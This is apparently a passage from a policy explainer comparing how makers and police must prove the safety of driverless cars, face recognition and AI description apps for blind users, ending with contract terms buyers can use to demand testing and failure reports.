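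A warning is weak protection if the app answers anyway, because users may have heard it only once and forgotten it. Most blind users of AI descriptions use them to read text, so a maker can foresee that somebody will photograph a medicine box. Under ISO 21448, a carmaker would have to analyse this kind of foreseeable misuse. An app maker could do the same analysis and have the app decline to read doses until tests show that it reads them reliably, offering meanwhile to connect the user to a person.

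### Who has to prove what

| Use | Who must show what | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, United States | The maker certifies that the vehicle meets equipment standards, and reports defects | NHTSA, and some states | Certification before sale, without federal approval; most scrutiny afterwards |
| Automated car, UN rules or Britain | The maker shows that the vehicle drives safely | An approval authority | Before use on the road, then during use |
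| Live face scan, EU | Police show that they need it for a permitted purpose | A judge or independent authority | Before each operation, except in emergencies |
| Face search, Detroit | Police show independent evidence against the candidate | A court, if someone challenges them | Before a line-up or arrest |
| App for blind users | The maker usually has to show little in advance | A regulator or court, after a complaint | Mostly after harm |

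The vehicle rules focus on the product, but a car can pass every test the authority requires and still meet something new. The police rules focus on each decision to use the software, and a judge can approve a lawful search even when the software makes too many errors on poor pictures. Apps for blind users have the fewest checks of either kind.

Buyers can close part of the gap by contract. A police force can make its purchase conditional on error rates measured on its own CCTV images, and a charity that recommends an app can require a test on photographs taken by blind people. The contract should also require the supplier to report new failures and repeat the tests after each major update, and let the buyer suspend the system if the results are worse than the agreed limits.
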